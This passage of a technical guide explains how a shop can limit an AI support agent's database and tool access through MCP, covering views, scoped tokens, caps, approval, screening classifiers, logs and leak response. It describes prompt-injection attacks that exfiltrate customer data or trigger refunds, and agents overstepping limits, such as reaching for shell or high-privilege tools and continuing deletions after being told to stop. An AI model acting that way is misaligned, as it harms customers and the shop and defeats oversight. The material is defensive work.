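The `SELECT` line allows only five columns, so the agent can't reveal a home address through this view, though a tracking number might still lead to one on the carrier's site. The database enforces this limit only if the agent's account can't read the `orders` table directly, so Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* also instructs developers to restrict access to the underlying tables.

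The `WHERE` line limits the rows to one customer. Ordinary Postgres can do the same with row-level security, but it's easy to set up wrongly. One common method stores the customer's ID in a session setting, and the security rule compares each row with it. An agent that can write its own SQL can change that setting and read another customer's orders. Views can also expose other customers' rows, because Postgres normally reads the tables behind a view with the rights of the view's owner, who may be exempt from row-level security.

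AlloyDB can limit an agent's access with database views that filter data by customer ID. The application passes the ID separately from the query, which Google Cloud says prevents the agent from getting around the filter. Google designed these views for queries that users or models write, and says they reduce the risk of prompt injection and of generated SQL that is broader than it should be even when the user means no harm.

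The shop's application takes the customer ID from the support ticket before the agent starts. The database then returns only that customer's orders, even if the email asks for other customers' orders. This protection fails if the application picks the wrong customer, which can happen, for example, when someone forges the sender's address on an email. The shop should therefore reply only to the address in the customer's record.

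### Why read-only access still permits theft

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing records, but a thief only needs a copy, as in the earlier CRM theft.

Read-only access doesn't limit who can see the data. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, gave its internal assistant read-only SQL access to an application that holds staff reviews, revenue and payments. According to the company's *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, this protected the data from changes but didn't control who could read it, so the company moved that decision into the application's permission rules.

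"Read-only mode" can mean different things in different products. Neon, a database host, says its mode restricts which tools are available, not the content of the SQL. If a general SQL tool remains available, the database account's permissions have to block deletions. According to a January 2026 developer's note in Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix*, Neon's mode also had a bug that made the software always treat the setting as off, so users with read-only tokens could still reach tools that create projects or delete branches.

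Supabase's version is stronger because it runs queries as a Postgres user that can't write and disables the other tools that make changes. MongoDB recommends using both its server's read-only option and a read-only database user. If one fails, the other should still block writes.

Developers can test this without a model. They log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a test record.

### The account and its token

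The shop creates a database account called `order_agent`, which can read the `agent_orders` view and nothing else. No other program uses the account, so the shop can disable it without disrupting other work. MongoDB warns that if an agent uses an employee's login instead, disconnecting the agent means changing the employee's credentials, and the logs don't show that an agent was involved.

For each ticket, the application also obtains an MCP token that is tied to that customer, has only the `orders:read` scope, and expires after 15 minutes. Refund proposals need a separate token with its own scope. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells developers to check scopes on every tool call, so a valid token isn't enough by itself. Okta, which makes login systems, recommends in *Best practices* that companies register separate applications for different kinds of users. The support agent and an administrator's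 agent would then have separate sets of scopes.

A short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. If a token issued at noon expires after 15 minutes, someone who finds it in a log file after 12:15 can't use it. A short lifetime does little against an agent that is following injected instructions, because the agent acts on them while the token is valid. If the job outlasts the token, the application will probably issue another.

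The MCP server's database password may stay the same for years. The shop should change it regularly and keep it out of the agent's container, as with the credential brokers described earlier.

### Specific tools instead of free SQL

The shop replaces `run_sql` and the payment company's tools with three of its own:

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| `list_orders` | Nothing | Returns the current customer's 20 latest orders |
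| `get_parcel` | An order number | Returns the parcel's location |
| `propose_refund` | An order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list | Saves a proposal but pays nothing |

The server takes the customer's identity from the token, and on every call it must check that the order number belongs to that customer. If a developer forgets this check in `get_parcel`, the agent can look up any parcel whose order number it guesses.

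The Agentic AI Foundation recommends separating tools that write from tools that read. The shop puts `propose_refund` on a second server, whose database account can only add rows to a table of proposals. A bug in the lookup code then can't create a refund, and an agent that only tracks parcels doesn't need the refund server at all. The shop's agent connects to both servers, so separating them protects it less.

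In OpenAI's API, the developer lists the three tools in `allowed_tools`. This also excludes any tools the server adds later, and Google Cloud warns that even trusted servers can add tools silently. Google's `excludeTools` setting instead hides the tools on its list, so a new tool remains available unless someone lists it.

Limiting an agent's tool list also blocks only one way for it to act on a production system. In a Google training exercise, the developer hides the database deletion tool from the agent, then asks it to delete the database anyway. The agent tries a shell command instead, which fails because its service account has read-only access. Because the prompt suggests the shell command, the exercise doesn't show how often agents would try one unprompted.

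At the end of the exercise, the developer switches back to a more powerful personal account with a single command. An agent with a shell could presumably run the same command, so the read-only account is a reliable limit only if the agent can't access a more powerful one.

### Do agents choose the narrower tool?

A developer might keep `run_sql` for unusual questions and expect the agent to use the narrow tools for everything else. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave this way on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete it.

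Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with errors that extra privileges wouldn't fix, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only five tasks, but it switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

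Newer models may be more restrained, and training can help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid using access its task didn't need. The share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%, but they conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes. An easier solution for the shop is to remove `run_sql`.

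### What `readOnlyHint` guarantees

A tool definition can include `readOnlyHint`, a label that describes the tool as read-only. The server's operator sets this label, and MCP doesn't check whether it's true. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that a server can set the label and still delete the user's files.

Some applications ask the user before running a tool that may change something, but skip the question if the tool is labeled read-only. A false label can therefore let a tool make changes without the user's approval. For this reason, the specification requires applications to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. Applications should also assume that an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes, though some follow this rule more strictly than others.

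Labels are still worth setting on the shop's own servers, where the same company writes and relies on them. MCP also has `openWorldHint`, which indicates whether a tool deals with outside parties. An application could use it to block tools that do so after the agent has read private data. The MCP project says developers who need a guarantee against exfiltration should use network controls or sandboxing.

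Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a policy that rejects any call to a tool not marked read-only, across a project or a whole organisation. The policy applies whatever the agent says, but it would let through a tool wrongly marked read-only. That's a reasonable risk because the policy covers only Google Cloud's own servers, which also means it wouldn't protect an order server that the shop wrote.

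### Caps on rows, requests and refunds

Caps limit the loss when other protections fail, but they work poorly with broad tools. Suppose the shop had kept `run_sql` with read-only access and allowed 60 queries an hour, each returning up to 100 rows. An attacker could take 6,000 customer records an hour and have all 200,000 in about 33 hours. The attacker could also go much faster by writing queries that combine thousands of records into a single row, so a row cap should be paired with a cap on response size.

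Neo4j's database server truncates long responses and stops slow queries, partly so that results don't overflow the model's context. Those settings also limit how much data one call can leak, but they don't limit the total leaked over many calls.

The shop sets these caps:

- `list_orders` returns at most 20 orders.
- The agent can make 30 tool calls per ticket.
- The application opens sessions for at most 200 customers a day.
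- Each order can have one refund through the agent, of up to 50 dollars.
- The whole shop pays at most 20 of these refunds a day.

The MCP servers can enforce the limits on orders and calls, and the application can enforce the limit on customers. The refund caps belong in the program that pays the refunds. That program holds the payment key, so the agent can't avoid its checks by using a different tool.

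The daily refund count has to cover all sessions together. If each session could make 20 refunds, an attacker with enough orders could send 50 emails and collect 1,000 refunds, or $50,000. If the count resets at midnight, 40 refunds could also go out within a few minutes, 20 before midnight and 20 after. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

A daily cap on refunds applies equally to deserved and fraudulent ones. If the cap is 20, the 21st customer with a late parcel after a snowstorm has to wait for an employee, and an attacker could use up the day's refunds before any real customer gets one.

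### The worst case before and after

With the caps in place, the most the shop can lose through refunds is

20 refunds × 50 dollars = 1,000 dollars a day.

This assumes that an employee approves every false proposal. If nobody notices for 30 days, the loss is 30,000 dollars.

In the careless setup, the agent could refund any payment. If the shop takes 10,000 dollars a day and the payment company allows refunds for 90 days, the agent could refund 900,000 dollars in one night. Refunds normally return to the card that paid, so an attacker would receive only the refunds for their own orders, but the shop would lose the full amount.

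The worst case for customer records depends on what goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | Careless setup | Tightened setup |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys one hostile email | All 200,000 customers' records | The sender's own orders |
| The agent obeys hostile emails all day | All 200,000 customers' records | The orders of up to 200 senders |
| Someone steals an order token | All 200,000 customers' records, until the shop cancels the token | One customer's orders, for up to 15 minutes |
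| Someone steals the order server's database password | All records, with the power to change or delete them | Five columns of every order, with no power to change them |

The tightened setup works best against prompt injection, because a customer who tricks the agent gets only their own data. An attacker who took over the ticket system could open sessions in other customers' names, but at 200 sessions a day, reaching every customer would take 1,000 days.

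The tightened setup is weakest against a stolen password. The order server has to serve every customer, so a thief with its password can supply any customer's ID. The thief can also connect straight to the database, where the caps on calls and sessions don't apply. The shop can reduce this risk by having the database accept `order_agent` connections only from the order server's machine.

### Google Cloud, Salesforce and Supabase compared

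A company that uses a vendor's MCP server depends on the controls the vendor offers. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* describes access controls based on the user's permissions, whereas Google Cloud and Supabase rely more on settings for the connection or the agent's account.

| | Google Cloud | Salesforce | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rights apply | Those of a user or a dedicated service account | Those of the user who signed in; no service accounts | Those of the developer who signed in |
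| Read-only access | A policy that blocks tools not marked read-only, or a read-only role | A separate server with only read operations | A setting that runs SQL as a read-only user |
| Narrower data | Roles for each service; secure views in some databases | Rules for objects, fields and records; fixed queries written by an administrator | A limit to one project |
| Narrower tools | Rules that name a tool | Custom tools with the company's own logic | Groups of tools the developer can turn off |

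Salesforce has the safest starting point. Its MCP servers are off until an administrator enables them, and an agent can't do anything its user couldn't do. The user's rights may still be broader than the task needs. The servers also don't support service accounts, so an agent can't use them for jobs like the nightly parcel check described earlier.

Google Cloud offers the most control but takes more work to configure. An account needs one role to use MCP tools and another for the service behind them. According to Google Cloud's *Access control with Identity and Access Management*, an administrator can also make access depend on the time or on a resource's name, so the support agent's access could end when the office closes. However, the read-only policy can't control servers for services that don't belong to a particular project.

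Supabase's server is the easiest to restrict, since the developer only adds settings to its web address. But developers who register their own OAuth application currently have to grant it write access to every scope. The read-only and single-project limits are set only in the address, so someone who stole the token could presumably connect without them. Supabase advises against using the server in production, so the shop would do better to write its own small server for live orders.

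### The cost of narrow access

The careless setup took a few minutes, but the tightened one could easily take a developer a week because it needs two servers, two database accounts, three tools and a program to count refunds. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said logins and credentials alone take one to ten days of engineering for a typical agent, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).

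Companies often postpone limiting an agent's permissions. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that it's hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow, and that companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better but rarely do.

Narrow access also makes agents fail at tasks they could otherwise do. The shop's agent can't answer a customer who asks which address a parcel went to, because the view leaves addresses out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should measure such false refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks they prevent.

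*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that finds out which tools a task needs. It runs the task in a sandbox, removes some of the tools, resets everything and checks whether the agent can still finish. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a small set of tools. On three benchmarks with 160 tools in total, it cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of the tasks.

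*PRISM* also measured the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach after gaining control of one tool, which fell from 100% with full access to 15.9%. In 6.8% of sessions, the software could not clearly determine which role applied and asked the user to confirm extra access. These results come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rate may be higher now.

The shop can do a simpler version by hand. It runs 200 old tickets through the agent on a test copy and counts the ones the agent can't answer. If 12 of them ask about the delivery address, the developer can add a tool that returns only the street name and the last part of the postcode. If only one customer asks for a full purchase history since 2019, an employee can answer that ticket.

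### How broad are deployed agents' permissions?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that many companies haven't done this work. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), 19% used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' own settings. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days but still had access. Some of these may run only once a quarter, but 44% hadn't run for 180 days.

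Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services could take on roles with seriously excessive permissions. The figure counts organisations where such a role exists, whether or not an agent has used it.

Agents that use an employee's login may have even more unnecessary access. Oso and Cyera's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) examined the permissions of 2.4 million workers and found that workers left 96% of their permissions unused. An employee may never open the payroll export, but an agent with the same login might try it when another approach fails.

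IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Nearly half were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said their organisations gave agents least-privilege access from the start. In another survey, described in Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended.

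Most of these figures come from companies that sell access controls, and their customers aren't a random sample of businesses. The Arrakis figures are the most useful because they describe agents' actual settings instead of managers' opinions. They also suggest an easy way to deal with forgotten agents, by giving the account itself an expiry date. If `order_agent` stops working unless someone renews it every 90 days, the shop doesn't have to remember to remove it.

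## What do human approval and logging add?

Human approval can stop a harmful call before it runs, and a log lets a company find out afterwards what an agent did. Approval works only if the reviewer recognises the harmful call, and people who answer many prompts often miss it.

### Approval in the Responses API

By default, OpenAI's Responses API requires approval before it sends any data to a remote MCP server. If the model tries to look up a parcel's location on the carrier's server, for example, the API holds the call and returns an `mcp_approval_request` with the tool's name and arguments. The shop's application shows these to an employee and sends the employee's decision back in a new request. Each call needs a separate decision.

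A developer can use the `require_approval` setting to exempt named tools or a whole server from approval. Exempting tools by name is safer because a tool the operator adds later will still need approval.

Developers should also check whether any library they use requires approval by default. OpenAI's JavaScript Agents SDK doesn't require approval for hosted MCP tools unless the developer turns it on. The SDK can also pause for approval before it runs the developer's own functions. Developers can set the conditions for a pause in code, so a shop could require approval only for refunds above 20 dollars.

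### Approval in the Agents API

OpenAI's guide to MCP connections in the Agents API describes no approval step, and OpenAI's technical reference, *Agents*, lists no approval setting for a saved agent's MCP tools. A developer who moves a job from the Responses API to the Agents API could lose the approval prompts without noticing.

A developer can instead use a function tool, which runs in the developer's own application. According to OpenAI's *Functions*, the session gives the application the function's name and arguments, then waits for a result. The application can ask a person for approval before it runs the function.

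OpenAI's *Build an SRE agent for incident response* describes an agent that investigates outages using read-only access to code and cloud records. If a recent software release caused the outage, the agent calls `propose_rollback`, and the application posts approval buttons in Slack. The example records the decision but doesn't carry out the rollback. OpenAI tells developers to verify the responder's identity and production access before they add that step, since otherwise anyone in the Slack channel might approve a production change.

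The application should save the arguments that the person saw and run exactly those. It also has to handle lost connections. If a function may have run but its result is missing, OpenAI advises checking the outcome before running it again.

### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval request for a refund might show order 1042, 45 dollars and the reason "late parcel". From this, an employee can't tell whether the parcel is late. The shop's application should add four things:

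- The exact arguments, including any long text. In the Cursor test described earlier, the approval window hid the part that contained the stolen key.
- The target system, and whether it is live.
- The effect, such as which card receives the money and whether the shop can reverse the payment.
- What prompted the call, including any outside text the agent has read.

The application should take these facts from the database and the original email, not from the agent's summary, because a persuasive summary can mislead an employee. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the input to its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

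Even a careful reviewer can miss an attack made up of ordinary calls, as in the CRM theft. An attacker could also have the agent look up one order at a time, and no single lookup would seem strange. With a shell, the agent might write a script in one step and ask to run it in another, so the reviewer needs to see the script as well as the command that starts it.

Finding these attacks requires looking at the whole session, and sometimes at several sessions. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

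### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the experiment measured. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

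Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so human review would have added almost nothing to auto mode.

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The 13.6% figure may be too low for the shop, because the testers had less to lose than an employee working on a live database, and a refund request is easier to understand than a shell command. But the shop's employees would probably also grow less attentive after dozens of prompts.

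People seem to think harder when an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections must be about style or approach, not safety.

Many users also turn approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, so a system designed to rely on constant approval may run without any.

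### Automated screening

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and by August was making it the default on several paid plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its two parts. One scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The other is a classifier that checks risky actions before they run, but it skips file reads and edits inside the project.

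The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action in more detail and may allow it. When it blocks something, the agent can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

The detailed second look saves interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through:

| Test | Quick check only | Both checks |
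|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for production systems, because it comes from agents that went too far while trying to help. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

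The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the tool results. This keeps hostile text in those results away from it, but also means it often can't trace where a value came from. If the shop's agent proposed a refund for order 1042, the classifier couldn't check whether that number came from the right customer's record or from a stranger's email.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to make 720 injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds.

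The comparison provides less evidence about auto mode, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

For ChatGPT apps, OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes screening of tool calls and a stricter control called parameter constraints, which let an administrator, for instance, limit an email tool to recipients at approved domains. Where a company can state such a rule in advance, it is a better choice than a person or a classifier because it isn't affected by fatigue and doesn't require guessing what the user meant.

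Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Screening is most useful for the many smaller actions that nobody would review carefully.

### Approve writes and outgoing data

The shop's limits allow 200 tickets a day and 30 tool calls per ticket. If employees had to approve every call, they could face 6,000 prompts a day. At ten seconds each, that would take almost 17 hours, and ten seconds isn't long enough to check much.

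If reviewers had to approve only refunds, they would see at most 20 requests a day. They could spend two minutes on each and finish within 40 minutes.

A company should require human approval before an agent writes data or sends it outside the company, and let ordinary internal reads run without approval. OpenAI offers administrators a similar setting for ChatGPT apps that allows reads and asks before writes. Reads still need limits, and some, such as opening a payroll file, are sensitive enough to justify asking for approval.

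Even a read-only call to another company's server sends data out, such as the tracking number in a parcel lookup. Code can check that the argument is this customer's tracking number and nothing else, so nobody needs to approve the call. If the tool also accepts a free-text note, a person should see the note before the agent sends it.

The best place to ask for human approval is the point where an action takes effect. The shop's `propose_refund` tool doesn't issue refunds itself, so it doesn't need an approval prompt. The payment program should ask for approval before it sends money, and an employee should read each reply before sending it. These two checks work the same way in the Responses API and the Agents API, and a change to an agent's settings can't remove them.

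OpenAI's default of asking for approval of every call makes sense during development because developers can see what a server requests before they decide which calls to exempt.

### What a useful log contains

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger has their address. To investigate, the shop needs a log showing who started each session, which tools the agent called, what arguments it sent, what the tools returned and where data went. The log should also record the time, the session ID and who approved each action.

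OpenAI's log for ChatGPT apps records both searches and their results. In OpenAI's example, one record shows a user's email address, the time, the app (Google Drive) and a search for recent architecture decisions. A second record, half a second later, lists the titles and links of two documents. Both records have the same conversation ID.

The Agents API saves each MCP call's server label, tool name, arguments, and output or error. The shop's application has to record which employee started the session.

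For a hosted shell, OpenAI advises recording both the hosts a command requested and the destinations it reached. The two can differ, for example when a site redirects the request. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* warns that the Agents API doesn't indicate when it has cut off a command's output, so an investigator shouldn't assume the saved output is complete.

OpenAI's record shows the request the MCP server received and the answer it returned, but not which database query the server ran or whether it kept a copy. The shop therefore needs its own logs for the server and the database. If the application gives each ticket an ID and includes it in every call, an investigator can match the logs by ID as well as by time.

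A log like this contains private data too. The shop should limit who can read it, keep credentials out of it and store it where the agent can't change it.

### How long the records last

| Record | Retention |
|---|---|
| Responses API calls with `store=true` | 30 days, unless the organisation uses Zero Data Retention |
| OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT | 30 days |
| Agents API sessions | OpenAI keeps the session's state; the application can delete it |
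| Data sent to another company's MCP server | That company's policy |

Keeping logs for 30 days may not be long enough. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip that Claude submitted, so a 30-day log would have expired six weeks earlier. OpenAI tells customers who need longer retention to download the compliance logs continuously. Customers have to start doing this before an incident, because the service doesn't supply records from before a company began using it.

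These logs are also too slow to stop an attack. OpenAI aims to make almost all events available within 30 minutes, but an agent can delete a database in seconds.

Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI doesn't keep the content of eligible requests. This protects privacy but leaves the customer dependent on its own logs. According to OpenAI's *Agents API*, the API doesn't support Zero Data Retention, even if the developer hosts the sandbox.

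OpenAI's promises about retention don't cover other companies. If the agent sends a customer's address to the carrier's MCP server, the carrier may keep it for years, and deleting the session at OpenAI doesn't delete that copy. Similarly, a company can have OpenAI store its data in Europe, but an MCP server may send that data elsewhere. The shop should therefore check a server operator's retention policy before connecting.

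### Responding to a suspected leak

Suppose an employee opens a draft reply on Tuesday morning and finds another customer's address in it. The shop should take these steps, preferably with two people so that the first two happen at once:

1. **Stop the session.** In the Agents API, the application should cancel the current turn. A message telling the agent to stop only steers it, and OpenClaw kept deleting emails after its owner sent one. The shop should also pause the ticket queue and any scheduled jobs, which could start new sessions.
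2. **Revoke the tokens.** The shop has to do this with the service that issued them. It should also disable the `order_agent` account and replace any password that code in the container could read. Cancelling the session doesn't stop a thief who already has a copy.
3. **Copy the evidence.** The shop should save the session's history, the container's files, and the server, database and network logs. A hosted shell's container may expire after 20 idle minutes, so this can't wait until the afternoon.
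4. **Delete the container.** If the shop hosts the sandbox itself, it has to shut down the machine too. OpenAI's *Session webhooks* warns that deleting a session doesn't stop the computer behind it.
5. **Reconstruct the calls.** An investigator lists the session's saved items in order, including the work of any subagents, which are extra agents that the main one starts.

The investigator looks for the first call that returned another customer's data, then works backwards to find the text that prompted it, which might be a line in the customer's email or a delivery note in the database. The investigator also works forwards from that call to find every later request that could have carried the data out. The database log shows which records the server read, and the network log shows which sites the container contacted.

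The investigator should then search other sessions for the same text, because an attacker may have sent it many times. If customers' data reached another company's server, the shop should ask that company to delete it. If the logs don't show which records were sent out, the shop should assume every private record in the agent's context or container may have leaked.
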